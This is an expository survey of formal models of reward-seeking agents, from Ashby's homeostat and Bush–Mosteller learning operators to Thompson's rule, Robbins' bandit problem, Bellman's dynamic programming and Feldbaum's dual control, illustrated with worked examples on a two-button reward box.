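# Formal models of reward-seeking agents and their environments

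## Agent, environment and the signals between them

A reward-seeking agent is a mathematical model of a system that acts, receives a score for its actions, and comes to act in ways that score better. The model connects the agent to an environment in a loop. The agent sends out actions, and the environment responds to each with an observation and a number called the reward. Control engineers, psychologists, statisticians and computer scientists have worked with versions of this loop since the 1930s and 1940s, often under different names. Today it is the standard setting of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs use rewards to improve through trial and error.

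These fields share much of the mathematics. They have disagreed more about how to interpret it, above all about what reward is. Reward could be a signal that changes the agent, as food changes the habits of a rat in a maze, or a quantity that the agent tries to get, as an investor tries to get a return. The same formulas often fit both interpretations.

### A box with one reward light

Andreae and Gaines (1966), in *An Introductory Description of the STeLLA Learning Machine*, presented the loop as a puzzle for a person sitting at a box, though they meant it for STeLLA, the machine they were designing. The box has a row of lights, each on or off, and below it a row of push-buttons, which the person may press one at a time and in any order. Under the buttons is a reward light, which the person tries to make flash as often as possible. Andreae and Gaines deliberately left open whether what lies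 behind the panel is linear or non-linear, continuous or discrete, random or deterministic. In a conference paper of the same year, *A Learning Machine in the Context of the General Control Problem*, they described the reward signal as the only information about the goal that reaches the machine.

In the model's terms, a button press is an *action* and the pattern of the upper lights is an *observation*. The *reward* is 1 when the reward light comes on and 0 when it stays dark. In other models the reward can be any number, and an unfavourable reward is a *penalty*. Older texts call the agent an automaton, a controller or a learning machine, and control engineers usually call the environment a plant.

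The *history* is the record of everything that has passed between the two sides so far:

h = a₁o₁r₁ a₂o₂r₂ … aₜoₜrₜ

A *policy* is a rule that takes the history and gives the probability of each possible next action, written π(a | h). In this formalism, the agent is its policy. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define an agent as a function from histories to action probabilities and see no real distinction between "agent" and "policy". The environment is a similar function, μ(o, r | h, a), which takes the history and the newest action and gives the probability of each observation and reward that might follow.

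These definitions put no limit on what the environment contains. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) notes that the designer of an agent can treat any environment, however complicated, as a device that draws the next observation at random from the right distribution. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) gives the example of an agent at a computer terminal whose environment is the World Wide Web.

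A much smaller box, with two buttons and no upper lights, is enough for a calculation. The left button turns on the reward light with a fixed probability of 0.8, and the right button with a fixed probability of 0.4. Someone who presses at random, choosing each button half the time, earns on average 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 rewards a press. The best policy is to press left every time, which earns 0.8 on average. The difference, 0.2 rewards a press or 20 over 100 presses, is the *regret* of random pressing.

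Together, π and μ determine the probability of any history. Under random pressing, the history "left, lit, right, dark" has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12. The two factors of 0.5 come from the agent and the 0.8 and 0.6 come from the box, so switching to a different agent or a different two-button box could change only the factors from the part that was replaced. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) gives the general formula, a policy term multiplied by an environment term, and treats the reward as one component of the observation, with no separate symbol.

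A policy that depends on the whole history is easy to define but hard to build. Each press of the small box has four possible outcomes (two buttons, lit or dark), so there are 4¹⁰ histories of ten presses, a little over a million. *2.1 Agents and Environments*, a section of the 2023 textbook by Poole and Mackworth, therefore separates the abstract function from the controller that implements it. The controller can use only its present input and what it has remembered, which the textbook calls its belief state. For the two-button box, it needs to remember only four running totals, the presses and flashes for each button, because these contain all the information in the history about the odds.

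### Which side is the agent

Without the reward, agents and environments are functions of the same form. An agent maps histories that end in an observation to probabilities over actions, and an environment maps histories that end in an action to probabilities over observations. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* that swapping the sets of actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. They illustrate this with a poker game between Alice and Bob. Each player's actions are the other's observations, so either player can serve as the other's environment.

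This complicates attempts to define an agent without mentioning reward. In the same paper, Abel and colleagues define two information-theoretic quantities. *Plasticity* is the influence of a system's observations on its actions, and *empowerment* is the influence of its actions on its later observations. They prove that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. They speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent exactly when it has both. But by their theorem, if one side of a coupled pair passes this test, so does the other. The test excludes the person who presses buttons at random, since those presses do not depend on the lights, but it gives no way to choose between Alice and Bob.

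Hutter had noticed the symmetry a quarter of a century earlier. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) models agent and environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. Each machine writes on the tape that the other reads and has a private tape for its own working. Reward, which Hutter called credit, "removes the symmetry somewhat". He gave the practical reason that humans will eventually be the environment of such a system, and they want to dictate what is good and bad without having it dictated to them. Some symmetry remains because the environment can still read part of the agent's output as credit and learn from it, although only the agent is required to learn this way.

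That duty cannot come from a reward symbol alone, because formally it is one more symbol on the tape. It comes from the *performance measure*, a function v that assigns each pairing of agent and environment a number based on the rewards. In the 2023 definition by Abel and colleagues, a reinforcement learning problem consists of an environment e, a measure v and a set of available agents, and a solution is any agent λ in the set that maximizes v(λ, e). They describe this as the problem of the agent's designer. One side of the loop is therefore the agent because somebody scores that side. The definition does not specify whether anything inside the agent represents the score or aims to raise it. It also leaves open where reward arises, so a function inside the agent could compute it, or it could arrive as a special number in each observation.

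(Even the line between the two sides depends on the observer's choice of boundary, according to Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*.)

### Adding up reward

A performance measure turns a stream of rewards into a single number. The obvious measure is the *total*, which works for an agent with a fixed lifetime. Over 100 presses of the two-button box, the best policy earns 80 rewards on average and random pressing earns 60. If the pressing never stops, both totals are infinite, so they can't be used to compare the policies. Poole and Mackworth point out in *12.5 Decision Processes*, another section of their textbook, that an endless stream of ones has the same total as an endless stream of hundreds.

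The *average* reward per step makes comparison possible again, giving 0.8 against 0.6. Gaines and Andreae used a measure of this kind when they set STeLLA to maximise its expected rate of reward. The average's weakness is that no finite stretch of experience affects it. A reward of a million followed by ones for ever has the same average as zero followed by ones for ever.

*Discounted* reward multiplies each reward by a *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and less than 1, for every step of delay:

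r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The weights have a finite sum, S. Since S = 1 + γS, S = 1/(1 − γ), and the discounted total of all future rewards is at most S times the largest single reward. With γ = 0.9 the sum is 10, so always pressing left is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. One can also read γ as the probability that the agent survives to make another press. The agent's expected lifetime is then ten presses, and 8 is the expected number of flashes. A policy's *value* is the expected total of future rewards under that policy, usually discounted in this way.

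| Policy in the two-button box | Average reward | Discounted value, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.8 | 8 |
| Left or right at random | 0.6 | 6 |
| Always right | 0.4 | 4 |
| Right ten times, then always left | 0.8 | about 5.4 |

The last row shows that the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. An agent that makes ten wrong presses and then plays perfectly scores as well as a perfect agent by the average, but worse than one that tosses a coin by the discounted sum. This matters a great deal for agents that have to learn, because they make most of their mistakes early. Those mistakes don't affect the average, provided they eventually stop.

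### State, visible and hidden

The two-button box has no state, so the past has no effect on what the next press brings. An agent that knows the odds only needs to pick the button with the better immediate chance of reward.

In a *Markov decision process*, the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the action. If the agent can also observe the state, it can ignore the rest of the history when choosing an action. *12.5 Decision Processes*, by Poole and Mackworth, gives an example in which Sam is either healthy or sick, and each weekend he parties or relaxes. Partying brings the larger immediate reward in both states (10 against 7 when he is healthy, 2 against 0 when he is sick), so an agent that considered only the next reward would party every weekend. But when Sam is sick, he has a 0.5 chance of recovering if he relaxes and a 0.1 chance if he parties. With a discount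 factor of 0.8, relaxing when sick has a value of 23.81 and partying when sick a value of 22.0, assuming he acts optimally afterwards. The best policy is therefore to party when healthy and relax when sick.

In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, the state is hidden, and the agent can use only the history of its actions, observations and rewards. Andreae and Gaines took a position between this and full observability by assuming that the upper lights identify the state of the environment well enough for the task, though not necessarily completely.

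Hidden state can make a simple environment hard to model, and how hard depends partly on how the agent behaves. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, consider an environment whose state is one hidden bit. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss, and the other leaves it unchanged. After either action the agent receives a noisy reading of the bit. An agent that keeps holding the bit gathers more and more evidence about its value, and can reach infinitely many degrees of confidence. A model that predicts the observations for every possible sequence of actions therefore needs infinitely many states. But if the agent is a simple controller that holds once or twice and then resets, only finitely many degrees of confidence occur, and a finite model covers everything the agent and environment will do together.

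### Acting well and adapting

The calculations so far assume that the probabilities are known, so finding the best policy is a matter of computation. Hutter remarks that if the environment is deterministic and completely known, and the sets of symbols and the lifetime are finite, one could in principle examine every possible behaviour and keep the best.

Suppose instead that a coin toss decided, before the first press, which of the two buttons has an expected reward of 0.8 and which has 0.4, and that nobody tells the person at the box. The result of the toss is a hidden state that never changes. More generally, Hutter notes that a probability distribution over environments can describe either an environment that really is random or a definite one that we don't know, and the mathematics is the same in both cases. Always pressing left now has an expected reward of 0.6 a press, no better than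 pressing at random. Now suppose the person presses left once, then stays with left if the light came on and switches to right if it did not. If left is the better button, the second press gives an average reward of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. If right is better, it gives 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.64. The mean is 0.68, so one look at the reward light raises the expected reward of the next press by 0.08, because the light is evidence about the box as well as part of the score.

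Andreae and Gaines described several ways to divide the work of finding a policy between designer and machine. In classical control, the designer studies the environment, works out the optimal policy and builds it into the machine. They compared the result to the innate behaviour of some animals, which is very useful in the right circumstances but stays the same when circumstances change. The machine could instead do the designer's job, gathering data until it could calculate an optimal policy and only then using it. They preferred what animals seem to do, which is to act on a rough policy as soon as possible and improve it while using it.

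The history-based definition does not support a distinction between machines of this last kind, which seem to change their policy, and machines whose built-in policy stays fixed. The person who stays after a flash and changes after a dark press is following one fixed function of the history, but can equally be described as switching between two simpler policies, "always left" and "always right". *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* calls such a switch a *learning rule*, which is a function that picks, for each history, one policy from a given set. The paper proves that every agent behaves as if it were switching in this way, and that this description holds for infinitely many sets of policies, none of which contains the agent itself.

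If every agent can be described as a learner, adaptive agents have to be distinguished by the rewards they earn in more than one environment, not by the form of their policies. An agent that always presses left earns 0.8 per press in the original box and 0.4 when the buttons are reversed, while an agent that uses the reward light can come close to 0.8 in both.

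## Adaptation as stability and as conditioning, 1940 to 1961

In a 1940 paper, "Adaptiveness and Equilibrium", the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proposed that adaptive behaviour is the behaviour of a system in stable equilibrium, a definition that does not use rewards. Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, developed this into a theory of how a nervous system could be a machine and still come to behave better with experience. His recurring example was a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may sniff at the fire, stalk it like a mouse or walk straight into it. The grown cat sits where the fire warms it, moves back when the flames rise and comes closer when they sink. Ashby wanted to know what kind of mechanism could change from the first behaviour to the second without anyone adjusting it.

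### Essential variables and a second feedback loop

Ashby treated organism and environment as two halves of one deterministic system, each acting on the other. He defined an organism's environment as the variables that affect it and the variables that its behaviour changes. For example, when a cyclist pulls back on one side of the handlebar, the wheel turns, the cyclist starts to tip over, the organs of balance in the ear respond to the fall, and the muscles push the handlebar forward again. Ashby, too, let the observer draw the line between organism and environment. A sculptor's chisel can count as part of the sculptor or as part of the material, and even the bones of the arm can count as environment if the observer is studying the brain.

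Ashby used the term *essential variables* for quantities that must stay within certain limits for an animal to live, such as blood pressure, body temperature and blood sugar. If a man's systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he soon dies, but cutting his hair from four inches to one has little effect. Ashby defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. Shivering and a cat's choice of a place by the fire are both adaptive because they help control body temperature.

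A thermostat does the same for the temperature of a room, but only if it is wired correctly. With its wires crossed, it keeps heating a room that is already hot. Some of the kitten's reactions are wrong in the same way at first, and Ashby proposed a second, slower feedback loop that could change them. He supposed that the organism contains quantities that stay constant for long stretches and act as the parameters of its behaviour, determining how it reacts to what it senses. They jump to new values only when an essential variable comes close to its limit.

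When the organism's reactions drive an essential variable towards danger, a parameter jumps and the organism reacts differently. If the new reactions fail too, another parameter jumps, and this continues until some setting holds the essential variables within their limits. That setting then stays, because nothing triggers another jump. Ashby called a system with a large enough supply of such parameters *ultrastable*. Each new setting differs from the last but has no better chance of working. The system improves because only bad settings trigger their own replacement, a process Ashby compared to natural selection.

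The earlier puzzle about fixed and changing policies also arises here. Ashby pointed out that the whole system follows one unchanging law if we include the parameters in the description. If we leave them out, the animal seems to switch spontaneously from one way of behaving to another. Di Paolo (2006) traces the ambiguity to timescale. On one reading, an ultrastable system is an ordinary regulator that can reorganise itself when it meets a new type of disturbance, so we can say that it has learned.

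### The homeostat

Ashby built a machine to this specification and called it the homeostat. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The magnets' angles were the main variables, and each had a safe range around its central position. Each magnet carried a wire that dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, so the voltage the wire picked up depended on the magnet's angle. The unit turned this voltage into a current proportional to the magnet's deviation from the center and sent it to the other three units, where it pushed on their magnets. Before acting on a magnet, each incoming current passed through one component that set its direction and another that set its strength.

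With some settings of these components, the pushes cancelled any deviation and all four magnets returned to the centre, but with others they amplified it and the magnets swung further away. In the second loop, a relay closed when a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, and a rotary switch moved to its next position, which gave the unit new settings for an incoming current. The switch kept stepping every two or three seconds until the magnet came back. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, which gave 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, and Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers.

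He then tried to upset the machine's stability. With a single unit feeding back into itself, he reversed the connection by hand. The magnet became unstable, the switch stepped once, and the new setting happened to be stable. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed and the fourth worked. He observed that an automatic pilot with its output reversed would, by contrast, keep increasing the aeroplane's roll to the very end. He also tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, which he had not considered when he built the machine. The machine became unstable and changed settings until it reached some that worked with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again because the new settings depended on the fibre.

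Ashby also trained the homeostat. He connected three units and pushed magnet 1, and whenever magnet 2 moved the same way, he forced magnet 3 to an extreme position. This happened on the first two pushes, and each time his intervention made the switches step. On the third push magnet 2 moved in the opposite direction, and it did so again in the next two tests.

Ashby could define punishment in exact mechanical terms, as a disturbance large enough to make the agent's parameters jump. He had more trouble with reward, which he described as supplying something, such as food, whose absence would act as punishment. He assumed that training by reward was not essentially different from training by punishment. So a good outcome leaves an ultrastable agent's current parameters unchanged and does not strengthen anything.

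Ashby claimed that animals must work this way. If a deterministic system reacts in one regular way all day and in another the next morning, something in it must have stayed constant, changed overnight and then stayed constant again. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that danger causes the change or that the change is blind. To get those features, Ashby also assumed that animals adapt by trial and error. He conceded that there was almost no direct evidence in living tissue for quantities that jump from one constant value to another. He also held that isolated deterministic systems always move towards equilibrium. A later assessment, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, calls this an overstatement, since some chaotic systems wander through nearly all their possible states without settling.

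### Keeping partial successes

Blind search works for four magnets, and Ashby asked how long it would take with a thousand variables, each with an even chance of becoming stable in any given second. If all of them have to become stable in the same second, the average wait is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. If they search one at a time, and each stays stable once it becomes stable, each takes two seconds on average and the whole process takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. (Ashby's book gives 8 minutes, which does not follow from his formula.) If all thousand search at the same time and each keeps its stability, the average wait is about 11 seconds.

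The homeostat could not keep partial successes, because every unit acted on every other and a failure anywhere could upset the whole. It also lost what it had already learned. After it adapted to one environment and then a second, it had to start from scratch when Ashby restored the first, whereas a child can learn two times three without forgetting two times two. Ashby concluded that a brain must consist of parts that are independent of one another much of the time. For example, a learner driver swerves when changing gear, but a practised driver can change gear without affecting the steering, so one skill can improve while the other stays as it is.

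With independent parts, improvement is gradual, as more and more of them become stable. The theory still lacks a graded reward, a quantity of which more is always better. Each essential variable is either within its limits or heading out of them. Imagine an ultrastable agent at the two-button box, where each flash of the reward light delivers a little food and hunger is the essential variable. If 0.4 meals a press are enough to keep hunger within limits, an agent that settles on the right button will stay there. The left button would give it twice as much food, but the mechanism does not respond to the difference. Tighter limits would make it leave the right button, but whoever sets them has to know how much food the box can provide. If the limits require 0.9 meals a press, the agent will never find a setting that lasts.

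### Reward as an operator on probabilities

Psychologists who studied conditioning already had a graded quantity, the strength of a response. They also distinguished two kinds of experiment, and Ashby restated the distinction in terms of feedback. In Pavlov's experiments the food arrived whatever the dog did, so there was no feedback from behaviour to outcome. Ashby described an experiment by Culler and colleagues that began without this feedback and then added it. They paired a tone with a shock to a dog's leg until the tone alone made the dog struggle and pull back the leg. Then they gave the shock with the tone only if the dog had not raised its foot. The struggling soon narrowed to a precise bend of the leg.

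In the early 1950s several theorists proposed equations for learning of this sort. *Estes' Statistical Learning Theory* dates the new era to a 1950 paper by the psychologist William Estes, with two papers by Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller following in 1951. They described an animal by the probability p that it will make a certain response on the next trial. What happens on the trial then changes p. In the simplest case, a reward moves the probability of the response from p to

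p + a(1 − p),

where a is a number between 0 and 1. The reward thus closes a fixed fraction of the gap between p and certainty. With a = 0.1, a response with probability 0.5 rises to 0.55, and one with probability 0.9 rises only to 0.91. The counterpart for a penalty moves p to p − ap, which closes the same fraction of the gap between p and zero. Bush and Mosteller (1953), in *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning*, call such rules *operators*, since each type of event acts on the probability in its own fixed way. The equations assume that the past matters only through the present probabilities, as Flood (1952), in *On Stochastic Learning Theory*, made explicit: the new ones depend on the old ones, the response just made and the event that followed it.

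Estes had reached much the same equation by modeling what happens inside the animal. In his model, a situation consists of many small stimulus elements, and a proportion p of them are attached to the response. On each trial the animal samples a random fraction a of the elements, and a reward attaches all of these to the response. The unsampled elements contribute (1 − a)p to the new proportion and the sampled ones contribute a, which again gives p + a(1 − p). *Foundations of Linear Models* confirms that its own model, the stimulus sampling model, and Bush and Mosteller's model coincide in special cases.

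For the two-button box, let p be the probability of pressing left, and assume that a press with a flash and a press without one have equal and opposite effects. Lowering the probability of pressing one button raises the probability of pressing the other.

| Press and result | Chance | New probability of left |
|---|---|---|
| Left, lit | 0.8p | p + a(1 − p) |
| Left, dark | 0.2p | p − ap |
| Right, lit | 0.4(1 − p) | p − ap |
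| Right, dark | 0.6(1 − p) | p + a(1 − p) |

If we multiply each change in p by its chance and add the results, the average change comes to

a(0.6 − 0.8p).

This is positive while p is below 0.75 and negative above it, so the average p settles at 0.6/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.75, where 0.2 and 0.6 are the chances of a dark press on the left and on the right. The size of a affects only the speed. With a = 0.1 and a start at 0.5, the average p is about 0.64 after ten presses and almost 0.75 after fifty. An agent that presses left three times out of four earns an average of 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7 rewards a press. That is more than the 0.6 from random pressing, which makes the behaviour "expedient" in the later vocabulary of automata theory, but less than the 0.8 from always pressing left.

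More experience does not remove the shortfall. Left fails one time in five even though it is the better button, and every failure pushes the agent away from it. An agent that has reached p = 0.99 drops to 0.891 after a single dark press. With a = 1, the agent stays after a flash and switches after a dark press, and in the long run it also makes three quarters of its presses on the left. After pressing both buttons a few hundred times, someone trying to make the light flash would stop pressing right. The operators contain no such aim; they describe reward only as a cause of change in the agent, and at a given p the size of that change does not depend on how many presses came before.

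Bush and Mosteller's model might be correct as a description of animals. They applied it to rats in a T-shaped maze, people choosing between two alternatives, and dogs learning to avoid a shock. Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne had run the dog experiment, giving thirty dogs 25 trials each. On each trial the lights went out, and the dog had ten seconds to jump a barrier before a strong shock came through the floor. In the fitted model, the probability of failing to jump in time starts at 1. Each shock multiplies it by 0.92 and each successful jump by 0.80, so one success lowers it about as much as 2.7 shocks. These values imply an average of 4.4 shocks before the first successful jump, and the real dogs averaged 4.5. Bush and Mosteller estimated the two multipliers from the same thirty dogs, which makes the agreement less impressive than it looks, but the model still reproduces the pace of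 learning quite well with only two numbers.

Both multipliers make jumping more likely. The shock acts as a penalty for staying put, and the successful jump acts as a reward even though its only result is that no shock follows. The model requires no assumptions about what the dog wants or expects, so it would fit equally well whether the dog jumped out of habit or because it had worked out that a shock was coming.

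### One reward, many decisions

Marvin Minsky brought this kind of reinforcement from the study of animals to the design of machines. His 1954 doctoral thesis at Princeton was about networks of artificial nerve cells that learn from reinforcement. In "Steps toward Artificial Intelligence" (1961), he described reinforcement as an operator that makes some part of a machine's recent behaviour more or less prominent in the future. The trainer who applies the operator only has to recognise success, and does not need to know how to solve the problem.

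In the two-button box, each flash follows a single press, so it is obvious what to reinforce. A game of chess has one result after dozens of moves, and each move may depend on many decisions inside the machine. Minsky called the difficulty of dividing credit for a win among these decisions the *credit-assignment problem*. The simplest operator would strengthen every decision in a won game, including blunders the opponent overlooked, and weaken every decision in a lost game, including the good ones. These errors might average out over enough games, but the number needed grows quickly with the number of decisions.

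Ashby had met a version of this problem in the nervous system. He pointed out that whether a tongue movement is right depends on what the teeth are doing, because a movement that is harmless while they are parting gets the tongue bitten when they close. His independent parts avoided the difficulty because each had its own variables to stabilise, so each could keep its success whatever happened in the others. A single reward for the whole agent does not show which parts succeeded. Minsky suggested that a machine could supply this feedback itself by learning which situations tend to lead to success and treating arrival in one of them as a reward. Temporal-difference learning later made this idea precise.

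## Reward as a quantity to maximise: bandits, Markov decisions and dual control, 1933 to 1965

Statisticians and engineers started with a person who already wants something, such as cured patients, money or cheap production, and asked how that person should act to get as much of it as possible. They treated a reward as a payoff to add up, and whether it also changed the agent was secondary.

Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, was interested in planning research and saw no objection to letting even very few data guide an action that must be taken before more can be collected. Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, applied this to two rival treatments. He preferred to shift gradually between them rather than use both equally up to a certain point and then drop one. If P is the probability, given the results so far, that the first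 treatment is better, the next case gets the first treatment with probability P and the second with probability 1 − P. The chance that the first treatment is worse but is chosen anyway is then P(1 − P), and the chance is the same for the second.

To calculate P, Thompson started from the assumption, or *prior*, that every success rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely for each treatment. He avoided the heavy arithmetic by using a cardboard box of ball bearings, some of which he had dulled with copper sulphate. The box held one white ball for the first treatment and one black ball for the second, plus another ball of the matching colour for every trial so far. He shuffled them into a line and read from the left. If the first treatment had failed r times and the second r′ times, he used the first whenever r + 1 white balls appeared before r′ + 1 black ones. Thompson proved that this happens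 with probability exactly P.

He tested the box on treatments whose failure rates he had set. In four runs of 40 trials each, one treatment always failed and the other failed half the time. The procedure chose the useless treatment 5, 9, 7 and 5 times, compared with 20 under an even split. With failure rates of 3/4 and 1/2, which are harder to tell apart, it chose the worse treatment 23 times in one run of 100 trials and 14 times in another.

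Thompson's rule also turns results into probabilities of action, but unlike with Bush and Mosteller's operators, each new result generally matters less as results accumulate. Suppose the left button of the two-button box has flashed on 8 of 10 presses and the right button on 4 of 10. Under Thompson's rule, the probability of pressing left is then 0.96, and one more dark press on the left lowers it to 0.93. Bush and Mosteller's penalty operator with a = 0.1 would lower it to 0.86. After a hundred presses of each button with the same success rates, one dark press on the left hardly changes the probability under Thompson's rule, but the operator still reduces it by a tenth.

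### Regret

Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, gave the problem its simplest form. A player has two coins of unknown bias and n tosses, chooses which coin to use for each toss, and gets a dollar for every head. The problem is how to make those choices; the player doesn't have to decide at the end which coin is better. Robbins saw this as a simplified version of the general question of how we learn, or should learn, from experience. Statisticians now call it a *bandit problem*, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024) credits Robbins with creating the field, which is still active.

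If the coins come up heads with probabilities α and β, a person who knew these probabilities would toss the better coin all n times and expect to earn n × max(α, β) dollars. Robbins subtracted what a given rule earns from this amount and called the difference per toss the loss "due to ignorance of the true state of affairs". The total over all tosses is the regret, which was 20 for 100 random presses of the two-button box.

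Robbins then examined a rule that keeps the same coin after a head and switches after a tail. This is the Bush and Mosteller model with a = 1, which describes how rewards affect an animal's behaviour, but Robbins assessed it as a way to make money. In the two-button box, the rule earns about 0.7 rewards a press, with a regret of about 10 over 100 presses. Its worst case is when one coin never lands heads and the other lands heads with probability 0.586. It then earns 17.2 cents a toss less in the long run than always tossing the better coin. Picking a coin at random and keeping it can fall short by an average of 50 cents a toss.

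Always choosing the coin with the better average so far does not eliminate the loss. In the two-button box, someone who tries each button once and then follows the averages has a 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 chance of seeing left stay dark and right light up. The average for left is then zero and the average for right can never fall to zero, so that person never presses left again.

Robbins prevented this with forced trials that become steadily rarer. For example, the agent could press left on presses 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, press right on presses 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, and follow the averages the rest of the time. In the first 10,000 presses, it would be forced to press right 99 times and would lose about 40 rewards by doing so. It would lose some more when the averages misled it, mostly early on. The stay-or-switch rule would lose about 1,000. Robbins proved that with forced trials of this kind the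 average loss per toss tends to zero, whatever the two coins are. He left open which rule has the smallest worst-case loss for a fixed number of tosses.

### Actions that change the situation

The two-button box has no state, but in most practical problems an action also changes the situation the agent faces at its next choice. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) set out a general method for such "multi-stage decision processes", in which a set of state variables describes the system at each decision.

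In *A Markovian Decision Process*, Bellman (1957) gave the example of a factory machine with several hidden sources of failure. The state records, for each source, how many items the machine has produced since the last inspection. At every stage the owner can keep producing, inspect the machine or replace parts. Inspecting costs money now, but it lowers the chance of defective items and breakdowns later. The best decision therefore depends on costs many stages ahead, which in turn depend on later decisions.

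Bellman solved this by working backwards. With one stage left, only the immediate reward matters. With two left, each action leads to states whose one-stage values are already known, and so on. He justified this method by what he called the *principle of optimality*: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state it led to. Otherwise, replacing them with better ones would improve the whole sequence.

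For discounted reward over an unlimited future, let V(s) be the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s. The total consists of the first reward plus γ times everything that follows from the next state. By the principle of optimality, what follows is worth V of that state. Averaging over the possible next states and choosing the best action gives the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

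where r(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next. There is one equation for each state, and together they determine all the values.

An example with two states shows how this works. In state A, staying gives a reward of 1, while moving to B gives 0. In state B, staying gives 2, while moving back to A gives 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9. No reward exceeds 2, so no value can exceed 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, which is the value of staying in B for ever. Staying in A for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Moving from A to B and staying there is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, so moving is better, even though it gives up an immediate reward of 1. Waiting one step before moving would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2.

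Whether the agent should stay in A or move depends on the discount factor γ. Staying in A forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) and moving is worth 2γ/(1 − γ), which are equal at γ = 0.5. Below 0.5, the agent does best to stay.

It also depends on how many steps remain. With γ = 0.9, working backwards from the end gives:

| Steps left | Value of A | Value of B | Best action in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | stay |
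| 2 | 1.9 | 3.8 | stay |
| 3 | 3.42 | 5.42 | move |
| 10 | 11.03 | 13.03 | move |
| 50 | 17.90 | 19.90 | move |

The values approach 18 and 20, and the best action no longer changes from three steps on. Bellman proved a similar result for undiscounted total reward. If every action gives every state at least some fixed positive chance of coming next, the best total over N steps grows like N times a constant that is the same for every starting state.

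Ronald Howard's 1960 book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* developed another method, *policy iteration*, which starts with a complete policy and improves it. If the policy is to stay in whichever state the agent is in, A is worth 10 and B is worth 20. Moving from A would then yield 18, so the policy changes to moving from A. A is now worth 18 and B is still worth 20. No further change helps, so the calculation ends.

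Both methods need the rewards and transition probabilities in advance, whereas later reinforcement learning methods could estimate the values from experience. After the calculation, the agent needs to observe only its current state, so disconnecting its reward signal would not change its behaviour. Reward here is a number in the designer's description of the problem, and the agent does not have to register it.

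### Beliefs as part of the state

When the probabilities are unknown, the reward signal matters again as evidence. Bellman and Kalaba (1959), in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes—I*, showed how to apply the same equation to such problems by enlarging the state to include both the physical situation and an "information pattern", their term for the agent's current probability distribution over what it does not know.

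Consider the box in which an unseen coin toss has decided which button flashes with probability 0.8 and which with probability 0.4. Let x be the probability that left is the better button. At the start, x is 1/2 and a left press flashes with probability 0.6. After a flash, the probability that left is better is (0.5 × 0.8)/0.6 = 2/3, and after a dark press it is (0.5 × 0.2)/0.4 = 1/4. So pressing left in state x = 1/2 leads to state x = 2/3 with probability 0.6 and to state x = 1/4 with probability 0.4. The agent can calculate these probabilities without knowing which button is better. The same calculation works for every x and for both buttons, so the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are the agent's beliefs.

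In general a belief is a whole function, which is awkward to store, but sometimes a few numbers are enough. Bellman and Kalaba studied a system that receives a random push of 1 or 0 at each stage, where the probability of a 1 is fixed but unknown. After m ones and n zeros, these two counts determine the controller's belief completely, given its prior. If the prior makes every probability equally likely, the chance that the next push is a 1 comes to

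(m + 1)/(m + n + 2).

This is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after a single 1 and 1/3 after a single 0. The counts replace the full history, as the four running totals did in the two-button box.

A hidden physical state can be treated in the same way, and Åström (1965) took up this problem in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. The agent bases its plans on its probability distribution over the states, which Åström (1975) calls the *hyperstate* in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*. Yuškevič (1976), in *Reduction of a Markov decision model with incomplete information*, reduced such problems to fully observed ones for very general sets of states and actions.

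The result is only as good as the prior. Universal agents later extended the prior to all computable environments, but Bellman and Kalaba needed a designer who could at least list the possibilities and say how likely each was. They knew this left out a good deal, and listed the state, the duration of the process and "even [...] the criterion function itself" (what the controller is supposed to maximise) among the remaining uncertainties.

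### Acting in order to learn

In Bellman and Kalaba's example, the random pushes don't depend on what the controller does, so it learns equally fast under every policy, whereas an agent facing a box of buttons learns about a button only by pressing it. In Moscow, Feldbaum (1960) introduced *dual control* in *Dual control theory. I* for problems in which actions affect both the reward and what the agent learns. *Dual Control of Multidimensional-Matrix Stochastic Objects*, by Mukha and Kako, describes the two aims as controlling the system as well as present knowledge allows and experimenting with it to control it better later.

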